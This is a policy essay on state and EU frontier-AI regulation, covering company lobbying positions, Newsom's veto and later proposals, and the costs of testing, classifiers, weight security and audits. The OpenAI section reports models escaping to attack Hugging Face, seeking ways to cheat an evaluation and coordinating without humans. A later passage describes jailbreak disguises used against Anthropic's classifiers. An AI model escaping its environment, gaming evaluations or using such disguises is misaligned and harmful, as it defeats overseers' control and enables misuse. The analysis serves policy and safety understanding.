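Anthropic's positions also seem inconsistent. In 2024 it wanted developers to choose the contents of their safety plans, and it worried that auditors would second-guess its precautions. Two years later it backed evaluators who would ignore those plans. But in August 2024 it had written that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and the Massachusetts vote came 23 months later. The sanction also differs, since the evaluators could embarrass a company but not stop it. A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and expects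 to look good when every company's results are public. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case Anthropic was willing to pay for the evaluations.

The proposal may never become law. The House version, which passed 148 to 2 on July 8, has no rules on frontier AI, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Negotiators from the two chambers began working on a compromise on July 30 and were still talking in early December. The bill fails if they don't finish by January 5, 2027.

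### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security.

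On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to use stronger security throughout development. Constantin noted that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, although Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. The request covered only models that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which is roughly what had happened in the recent escapes.

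In 2026, OpenAI asked for a duty that it described as very expensive. It said that its own new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had tried to avoid duplicating a few hundred thousand dollars of paperwork.

One explanation is that a legal duty to keep safeguards OpenAI had already built would add little to its costs, while rivals without them would have to catch up. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors. For now this is doubtful, because SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. The rivals it could hurt would be Anthropic, Google and Meta. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and that concern for safety could coexist with a desire for competitive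 advantage.

OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He said OpenAI had not backed some of them before but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He cited Astra, signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist that the situation called for "extreme caution". He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into.

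The four bills asked less of OpenAI than the announcement might suggest:

- SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the equipment for it, to follow federal screening standards.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.

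Of the four bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119 puts its main duties on companies like OpenAI. All four had passed the legislature by the time OpenAI endorsed them, so its support could only affect whether Newsom signed them. Within a few weeks, OpenAI both supported SB 813, which creates a supply of approved evaluators, and opposed the Massachusetts proposal, which would make developers use them.

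Public pressure was growing at the same time. On September 3, six days before OpenAI's endorsements, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called the incidents a "warning shot". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged the developers to agree on a framework for pacing their work that outsiders could verify. An endorsement was an easy way to look responsive, though the timing alone doesn't prove that this was the reason.

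The attack cannot explain the whole reversal, because OpenAI had already backed Illinois's mandatory audits, to the surprise of Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described OpenAI's campaign in the states as a backup plan after its push for friendly federal legislation stalled. OpenAI calls the plan "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress then adopts nationwide. OpenAI's federal blueprint would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that the super PAC OpenAI's president helped to fund was meanwhile trying to get state AI laws preempted. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows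 OpenAI's strategy shift*, saw the same change of approach in OpenAI's negotiations over a chatbot law.

New evidence better explains the August request, because the request's details match what went wrong in July. The audits and the preference for identical laws look more like strategy. OpenAI's September post also overstates its past support a little. It lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill. In public, OpenAI asked for a way around the bill and then welcomed the result.

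### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom's position changed too. In September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting report came out on November 18, two days after the state sued OpenAI.

The recommendations would go beyond SB 1047 in several ways. The state would set baseline standards for developers and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 72 under SB 1047. They would have to show that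 they could shut down their models, and officials could order a shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger that its developer could not or would not contain.

The report also suggests that the state might assign evaluators to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own. A METR staff member told a state hearing that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*.

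Anthropic told Johnson that it was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. This is consistent with its own federal framework, which had already proposed assigning evaluators at random. The statement does not endorse the shutdown power. The other five developers' positions on the package are not established.

OpenAI's earlier statements could support either side of the argument over a shutdown order from California. In September it said that governments should set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and that its own framework required it to halt work it could not make safe. But in July it had warned against states in effect making national security decisions for the whole country, which such an order would do. Meta would presumably be more opposed to the order, since it thinks a month's delay could lose America its lead.

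A company could sincerely accept that it should be able to shut down its models and still oppose a power to order a shutdown, because the costs are very different. A developer that runs a model on its own servers spends almost nothing to be able to turn it off. But a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $137 million a day, so a mistaken order that took all its models offline for three days would cost it roughly $411 million.

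In *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Saxena (2026) reported that Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations in January. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought the states were the best hope for quick action. On December 7, legislators introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Companies will now have to respond to actual bills.

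### The same duty at different prices

OpenAI and Google promised in Seoul to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, fought a bill that would have required this, and then signed a European Code with more detailed requirements. This suggests that direct cost was not their main objection. A safety test costs about the same whichever government requires it, and less the second time, because the developer can reuse the results. A developer worried mainly about cost should therefore have resisted similar tests and plans about equally everywhere, or more where they were new to it.

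The European signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because the AI Act applied to the companies whether or not they signed. Growing revenue could also explain some of the softening since 2024, since a fixed cost matters less to a richer company. But it can't explain why OpenAI accepted one outside review in a Massachusetts bill and rejected another in the same summer, because neither would have cost much. Only the review it rejected would have let an outsider publicly contradict the company about how dangerous its model was.

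OpenAI, Google and Meta have mostly been comfortable with duties whose content they control, and have resisted those that let someone else, particularly a state, make the judgement. They seem to want to avoid an adverse decision, which could mean a delayed release, a lawsuit or a shutdown. Anthropic is the exception in Massachusetts, so building frontier models does not by itself make a company averse to such duties. OpenAI's request to California shows that a developer may even ask for an expensive duty, at least once it has paid for the safeguards and had a say in the wording.

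## Which obligations better safety methods would make cheaper

Better safety methods can make a legal duty cheaper only where the duty involves technical work, such as running tests or screening dangerous requests. People still have to take responsibility for audits and stop managers from retaliating against employees. The table ranks the main duties by how much of their cost new methods could remove.

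| Duty | Main costs | Advance that would help | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Expert time, delay | Automated tests and grading | Much cheaper |
| Safeguards against misuse | Computing, wrongful refusals | More efficient classifiers | Much cheaper |
| Protecting model weights | Security staff, slower research | Machine-written security proofs | Much cheaper in parts |
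| Third-party audits | Fees, staff time, risk of a bad finding | Automated checks of records | Partly cheaper |
| Incident reporting | Detection, investigation, legal risk | Automated monitoring | Cheaper detection only |
| Writing and publishing a framework | Senior staff, lawyers | Help with drafting | Barely changed |
| Shutdown capability | Lost revenue if anyone uses it | None needed for models on the developer's own servers | Barely changed |
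| Whistleblower protection | Procedures, legal risk | None | Barely changed |

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all of them include risk assessment, risk reduction and a published safety framework. Cheaper tests and safeguards would therefore lower the cost of meeting duties that almost any future law is likely to contain.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

To test for a dangerous capability, a developer writes tasks that stand in for a real danger, has the model attempt them, grades the results and compares them with the limits in its safety framework. Experts account for most of the direct cost.

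Automation helps most with running and grading the tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its defences against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final version, and language models graded the answers against checklists. At two minutes per attempt, an expert would have needed about 6,600 hours to do the grading.

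The testers still spent an estimated 1,736 hours on their attacks. The researcher's salary that The Future Society used works out to about €212 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, so the work would cost roughly €370,000. That is more than half of what the group budgeted for all internal evaluations of a 10²⁶ model, and it covers only one type of safeguard.

These figures suggest that automation can save a lot of expert time, but they don't measure how much. Good public measurements are hard to find, and METR's ten-day assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was too narrow to compare with a full evaluation.

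A test can also delay a release. In February 2025, a controlled trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then unreleased, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of Anthropic's testing team left a conference to study the results, and after hours of analysis they still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic held the model back for ten days, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which cites an investigation by TIME.

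A ten-day wait would cost the developer in the earlier example about $68 million, assuming $50 billion in yearly revenue, 5 percent of which depends on the new model. To shorten its wait, Anthropic needed a clearer trial result, or the same result earlier. Halving the price of the trial would not have helped. Automation can help only to a limited extent, because a controlled trial needs human participants, and automation can't make them work faster.

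### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this training with prompts designed for the purpose, called jailbreaks. Some developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. A classifier costs money whenever someone uses the model, and it annoys customers when it blocks a harmless request.

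Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. Anthropic reported that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that it added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

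The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, adds only about 1 percent to the computation required. Most of the reduction comes from a probe, a simple formula that checks the calculations the model already makes for signs of danger. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier for a second check.

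Anthropic's 1 percent figure is overhead relative to Claude Opus 4, a model so large that any classifier's overhead looks small. The table below is fairer because it compares every system with the same predecessor, an updated version of the 2025 classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated 2025 classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 730 |
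| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 8.9 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 500 |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87 percent drop Anthropic advertised, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, because the updated older system had already fallen to 0.073 percent by the time of this comparison. The new system refused about a third fewer requests than the updated older one, but slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

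The evidence that the new system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate they would have found between three and four, so luck could explain some of the difference. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. But experts working outside the bounty programme found such jailbreaks for the intermediate two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

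If a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing to serve its models, a classifier that adds 23.7 percent to that spending costs $237 million a year, and one that adds 1 percent costs $10 million. The difference, $227 million, is about 150 times The Future Society's estimate of what all the tests and paperwork cost for one large model.

That estimate left out the cost of running safeguards, because The Future Society assumed developers already filtered harmful speech. That is reasonable for Anthropic, which chose to run classifiers. A developer that would not otherwise have run them could have faced much higher costs than the estimate suggests, at least at 2025 prices. Cheaper classifiers do little for a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

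### Protecting model weights

A developer protects its model weights by limiting which employees can reach them, securing the servers that hold them and watching for intruders. It has to pay security staff, and its research slows because its researchers can no longer use the models as freely.

Some break-ins exploit bugs in ordinary software. Formal verification can rule out particular kinds of bug by proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. The method is old, but it used to be too expensive for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

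In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. They started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes but can't try every possible input. Anthropic turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, which the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected.

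The work took a few weeks and covered 239 of the fuzz tests' entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, put the proofs at about 180 million lines and reported that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

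No team of people could have written 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. But the comparison with seL4 makes the new method look better than it is, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program won't crash.

In July 2025, Category, a company that builds blockchain software, spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction its system accepted could pay its fee. It later wrote that it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95 percent of that proof, which would leave about a day of human work. This is the company's guess, and nobody repeated the proof to check it.

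Machine-written proofs are less risky than most AI output. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes correctly describing the software and its intended behaviour. They work for a company that sells this service, but the October results support them. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. Researchers compared it with the standard version on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. The roughly 850 programs on which they differed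 were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

The proofs cover only part of the problem of protecting a developer's model weights. They assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a computer, so they don't rule out hardware faults or errors that arise when several processes run together. A thief who bribes an employee or steals a password doesn't need a software bug. Proofs could make it much cheaper to secure the software around a model, but would do little to reduce the cost of vetting staff and restricting access.

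### Audits and incident reports

Part of an audit is routine comparison of a developer's records with its promises. If a developer's framework promises a particular test before every release, software could check thousands of records to see whether the test took place. The auditor would still have to judge whether an unusual case broke the promise, and take responsibility for the conclusion. Developers also seem to worry more about an outsider publicly finding fault with them, and cheaper record-checking wouldn't change that.

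Better methods could also save money on external evaluations by making repeat evaluations less likely. The Future Society's €410,000 estimate for a 10²⁶ model includes a 90 percent chance of paying for a second evaluation. If developers could use better tests of their own to find and fix problems beforehand, that chance might fall to 10 percent. The expected cost would then be about €237,000, a saving of 42 percent, even if the evaluator charged the same price per evaluation.

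To meet incident reporting rules, a developer has to notice a problem, investigate it, decide whether the law requires a report, and send the report before the deadline. Automated monitoring of deployed models can reveal incidents sooner and with fewer staff, but people still have to investigate them. It can also increase the number of reports. If a developer has ten reportable incidents a year and notices three, a system that catches nine will triple its reporting work and give regulators and plaintiffs six more incidents to ask about. The extra reports benefit the public but raise the developer's costs.

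### Duties that depend on people and law

A safety framework costs almost nothing to publish once it is written, but writing it takes up senior staff's time because the company has to decide which risks it will accept and what it will do if a model poses greater ones. A language model can draft the text, but the company still has to make those commitments itself.

The Future Society puts the cost of documents and quality management at €360,000. About €330,000 of that is for the quality management system and only €20,000 to €30,000 is for the technical documentation, so a tool that wrote the documentation for free would save less than a tenth of the total.

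Better safety methods would also do little to lower the cost of a shutdown capability, because turning off a developer's own servers already costs almost nothing. More reliable tests might make mistaken shutdown orders rarer, but a developer could still reasonably worry about who was allowed to order a shutdown.

Whistleblower protection requires a company to set up a reporting channel, train managers and refrain from punishing employees who use it. Better safety methods would do little to reduce this work. Legislators also vary the duty for legal reasons unrelated to technology. Prović notes that the final EU Code dropped the whistleblower provisions that appeared in earlier drafts and instead refers to an existing European directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States.

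Penalties are also set by law. A safer model makes a developer less likely to pay one, but it does not lower the maximum.

### If evaluations cost 90 percent less

The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP costs €1.41 million. Evaluations make up about three quarters of that, and documents and quality management make up the rest. If better methods cut the cost of evaluations by 90 percent, the total would fall by about two thirds. The 90 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured a saving of that size across a developer's whole testing programme.

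The last column reduces only the time of the researchers and outside experts. Cutting the entire cost of internal and external evaluations by 90 percent would be simpler, but it would overstate the savings from automation. Operations and legal officers account for about €267,000 of the €644,000 for internal evaluations, and the external estimate includes a flat fee and the developer's own staff time.

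| Item | Original estimate | All evaluation costs fall 90% | Only researchers' and outside experts' time falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €644,000 | €64,000 | €304,000 |
| External evaluations | €410,000 | €41,000 | €268,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €1.41 million | €465,000 | €932,000 |
| Share of a $100 million training run | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

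Cutting evaluation costs by 90 percent reduces the total cost by only 67 percent, because the paperwork costs as much as before. Paperwork then makes up more than three quarters of the total. If automation replaces only the technical experts, the total falls by about a third.

Even the larger saving is only about $1 million per model. If the same methods let the developer with $50 billion in revenue release its model one day sooner, that would be worth $6.8 million under the earlier assumptions. So a developer choosing which research to fund would gain more from a test that gives a clear answer quickly than from one that is only cheap.

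### Why the savings may not last

More capable models need harder tests. In 2023, The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, compute would have to grow a hundred-million-fold to cancel out a 90 percent saving. If each new generation of models instead needed twice as much testing as the last, the saving would disappear within four generations. The slower rate is only an assumption, and it doesn't account for a sudden increase in testing when a model gains an entirely new dangerous ability.

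Anthropic's classifiers show how such a jump can happen. After the first version came out, testers learned to scatter a dangerous question through computer code for the model to reassemble, or to have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavourings". Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier could recognise these tricks more easily if it read the question and answer together, but this initially took 50 percent more computing. That overhead fell only after further engineering. The tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent normally, but 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with another. Attackers therefore have a reason to look for disguises that weaken the model less, and developers will have to pay to counter those too.

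AI also makes attacks easier. One reason Anthropic gives for proving that software is secure is that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs that remain. Even if each proof costs less, a developer could therefore spend more on security than before.

People tend to use a method more when it becomes cheaper. Kleppmann expects cheap verification to lead companies to verify far more software, including the growing amount that AI writes. Legislators could likewise respond to cheap evaluations by requiring more of them. The Massachusetts proposal would require one every 120 days. If the price fell by 90 percent, a legislature could require one every 12 days at the same total cost.

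Even without a new statute, a cheaper method can change what the law requires. American judges and legal scholars often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing to serve its models could use a misuse classifier to lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The classifier would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year. At the 2025 overhead it would cost $237 million a year, so under Hand's formula the developer would not be negligent for going without it. At the 2026 overhead it would cost $10 million, and going without it would be negligent. A company that had lawfully spent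 nothing would now have to spend $10 million a year or risk being liable for the catastrophe. The lower overhead would therefore raise that company's costs, even though society would gain a net $10 million a year from the classifier.

A company can be held liable even if its competitors did no better. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable after a storm sank the barges they were towing. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed the weather warnings. Few other tug companies supplied receivers, but they were cheap, and the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

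The effect of a better safety method depends on how the law sets its standard. SB 1047 would have compared developers with their peers, so a cheap method that spread through the industry would soon have become hard to refuse. The EU requires "state-of-the-art" measures, and under the draft that The Future Society studied, providers would also have had to take account of the latest methods of measurement. Under SB 53, a new method becomes binding only when the developer writes it into its own framework, although an injured person could still argue in a negligence suit that the developer should have used it.

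## Would cheaper safety methods have changed the outcome?

Automated evaluations would have made a bill like SB 1047 cheaper to comply with, but most of its opponents had other concerns. A test that everyone accepted as showing whether a model was dangerous would have addressed those concerns more directly, as would safeguards that stayed in an open-weight model after other people modified it. The outcome also depended on government officials. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and three European governments nearly removed the rules for general-purpose models from the AI Act.

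### A worked example

The burden identity can show how much each advance would have been worth to each kind of opponent. Suppose a closed developer faces the costs used in earlier examples:

- $1.5 million in direct compliance costs
- $6.8 million for a one-day delay
- $2 million in liability that the bill adds
- $10 million for extra tests, because the developer doesn't know which ones the state will want
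- $20 million in precedent cost, from a two-point rise in the chance of a later $1 billion rule

That comes to about $40 million. An open-weight developer has the same costs, plus an expected loss of $50 million from a 10 percent chance of having to withhold a model whose open release is worth $500 million. An investor who owns 10 percent of five closed developers bears about $10 million of their costs, and loses $50 million if the precedent lowers the value of $5 billion in AI holdings by 1 percent.

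Suppose that an accepted test removes the delay and uncertainty and halves the added liability, and that lasting safeguards cut the chance of having to withhold an open model from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| Opponent | No advance | Direct costs 90% lower | Accepted test | Lasting safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | $40 million | $39 million | $23 million | $40 million |
| Open-weight developer | $90 million | $89 million | $73 million | $45 million |
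| Investor | $60 million | $59 million | $51 million | $60 million |

The $2 million campaign in the earlier example is worth its cost only if the bill's burden exceeds $20 million. The burden is above that for all three opponents in every column, so they would keep fighting. But the closed developer with an accepted test would stop if it put the precedent cost below $17.5 million. Because the result depends on the precedent cost, which nobody can measure, the opponents' actual behaviour is a better guide.

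### Direct costs 90 percent lower

The closed developer saves $1.35 million, which is too little to matter. Supporters of regulation have published estimates that imply an even smaller saving. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a good set of pre-release evaluations costs about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent training Gemini. Cutting that cost by 90 percent would save Google about $210,000.

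The blogger Scott Alexander used a higher figure in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that the evaluators METR and Apollo Research spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a company doing similar work itself. That is 0.1 percent of $25 billion, the low end of what he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested 1 percent of training costs for everything. If they are right, testing is a tenth of the total, and making it 90 percent cheaper would lower the total from 1 percent of training costs to 0.91 percent.

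Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that even the higher figure leaves out how much rules slow an organisation down. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and Krishnan thinks they slow the company down by far more than their 2.5 percent share of the staff. He didn't measure this, and he accepted that Facebook presumably considers the lawyers worth having. Although Alexander and Krishnan disagree about regulation, both treat the money spent on the tests as a minor part of its burden.

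Cheaper safety methods alone would not have led any of the three opponents to drop their opposition. This is the least likely of these judgements to be wrong, because the developers accepted similar tests elsewhere and the investors would not have paid for the tests directly.

### An accepted test

An accepted test mainly reduces the cost of uncertainty. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests a law could use one through "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a law now that takes effect only once software can do most of the work of complying. The two lawyers usually take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap.

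Their example is a ban on exporting the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would start a month after the commerce secretary found a tool that could identify such models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of safe models, miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per model.

A trigger like this would have answered the complaint that SB 1047 relied on tests that did not exist. But it could also have kept the law from taking effect for years, because the companies' own tests for biological weapons were still inconclusive in 2025. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool is ready.

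Even a tool that correctly classified 99% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones would leave room for dispute. If developers submitted 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, the tool would flag about ten dangerous models and about ten safe ones. A developer whose model failed could fairly argue that it was as likely to be safe as dangerous.

Under SB 1047, passing a test would have helped a developer in court only as evidence of reasonable care. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies that properly use an approved tool could be presumed to have complied, though the state could try to rebut this. A stronger version would rule out negligence suits altogether. Legal protection might be worth more to a company than the money saved by a cheaper test.

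Anthropic would probably have moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to full support, because its main fear was that officials would guess wrong about an immature science. OpenAI is harder to predict. It would more likely than not have stayed opposed, though the evidence for this is thin. In 2024 it asked for federal rules, which no safety test could provide, but it later accepted a milder state law. In 2026 it opposed independent evaluations in Massachusetts, where a more credible test would have made a bad result more damaging.

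Any developer that expected its models to fail the test would have had more reason to oppose the bills. Even a 5 percent chance of having to abandon a $1 billion model is an expected loss of $50 million, which is more than the roughly $18 million the test saves the closed developer in the example.

An accepted test would have resolved Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks, but it would not have helped Meta publish a model that failed the test. Andreessen Horowitz would almost certainly have kept opposing the bill, since it also objected to SB 53, which was much clearer.

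### Safeguards that survive modification

Lasting safeguards would have helped open-weight developers most, by making them less likely to have to withhold a model or be held responsible for someone else's version of it. Together with an accepted test, they would have cut the burden in the example from $90 million to about $28 million. A closed developer would have gained nothing and might have faced stronger competition from free models. An investor's startups would have had a more secure supply of open models, but the precedent would have worried the investor just as much.

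Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face are the most likely to have switched to supporting the bill, since they already supported its goals and their best argument was about modified copies. Meta would also have lost its main public argument and might have become neutral, but this shift is much less certain because Meta later kept its flagship model closed without any such law.

Other opponents would still have opposed the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the bill in good faith, but said no amendment could fix the basic fault that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Lasting safeguards would weaken this argument without necessarily changing the signatories' minds. Andrew Ng's comparison with electric motors assumes that the maker can't prevent misuse. If an AI developer could prevent it, regulating development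 would make more sense, and a court might well consider a developer careless for leaving the protection out.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's opinion mattered more than any company's in September 2024, because the legislature had already passed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he worried about the industry in general but did not mention what developers would have to spend on tests, audits or reports. He began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure that also appears in the opponents' economic study, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

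He wrote most about the bill's focus on size. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This last objection was unfair because the bill's safety duties concerned catastrophic harm, not everyday uses. His point about small models is reasonable, but it supports regulating more companies, which the industry did not want.

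Newsom also objected to the lack of evidence. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The eight House Democrats who asked him for a veto had also complained that the science was immature, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). He wrote of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the exact words Zoe Lofgren had used in her House Science Committee letter to Wiener. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that her argument had reached his office.

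Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He thought California had a role in regulating AI's national security risks, that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". The bill would mainly have made the largest developers adopt and follow such protocols, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

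Newsom's decision to sign SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, helps show which of his reasons mattered. SB 53 also starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies regardless of where customers use a model. If those had been his decisive objections, he should have vetoed it too. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) emphasised that the experts he had convened had produced an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models. His demand for evidence therefore fits his behaviour better than his complaint about size does. But SB 53 also required much less of companies and met less resistance from them, so the evidence may not have been what changed his mind.

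A governor publicly justifying a veto can choose the most respectable reasons available. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists that session and says it alarmed prominent politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. By contrast, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cites polling in which 82 percent of Californian voters supported the bill's core provisions, though the center's sister organisation co-sponsored the bill.

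Cutting direct costs by 90 percent would not have addressed any of Newsom's written objections. Lasting safeguards for open models would not have either, since he did not mention open models. An accepted safety test would have addressed much more of what he wrote. Legislators could have covered any model that failed it, whatever its size, and if it cost $10,000 a model, they could have asked small developers to use it too. Repeating the test over several generations of models would also have provided much of the trajectory analysis he wanted. The test would not have addressed his objection about high-risk settings, and legislators would have had to rewrite the bill around it. Even then, the chance of Newsom signing the bill would have been no better than 50 percent. That estimate is the least certain judgement here, because nobody outside his office knows how much the lobbying mattered.

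### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

European governments had resisted similar rules a year earlier. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to put binding duties on developers of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. On 18 November, less than three weeks before the planned final round of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing these duties.

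In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments of Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a two-tier system with stricter rules for some models. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's capabilities, limits and intended use, along with the results of any bias studies and security tests. A public body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. Penalties could come later if developers repeatedly broke their codes of conduct and an impact assessment supported them.

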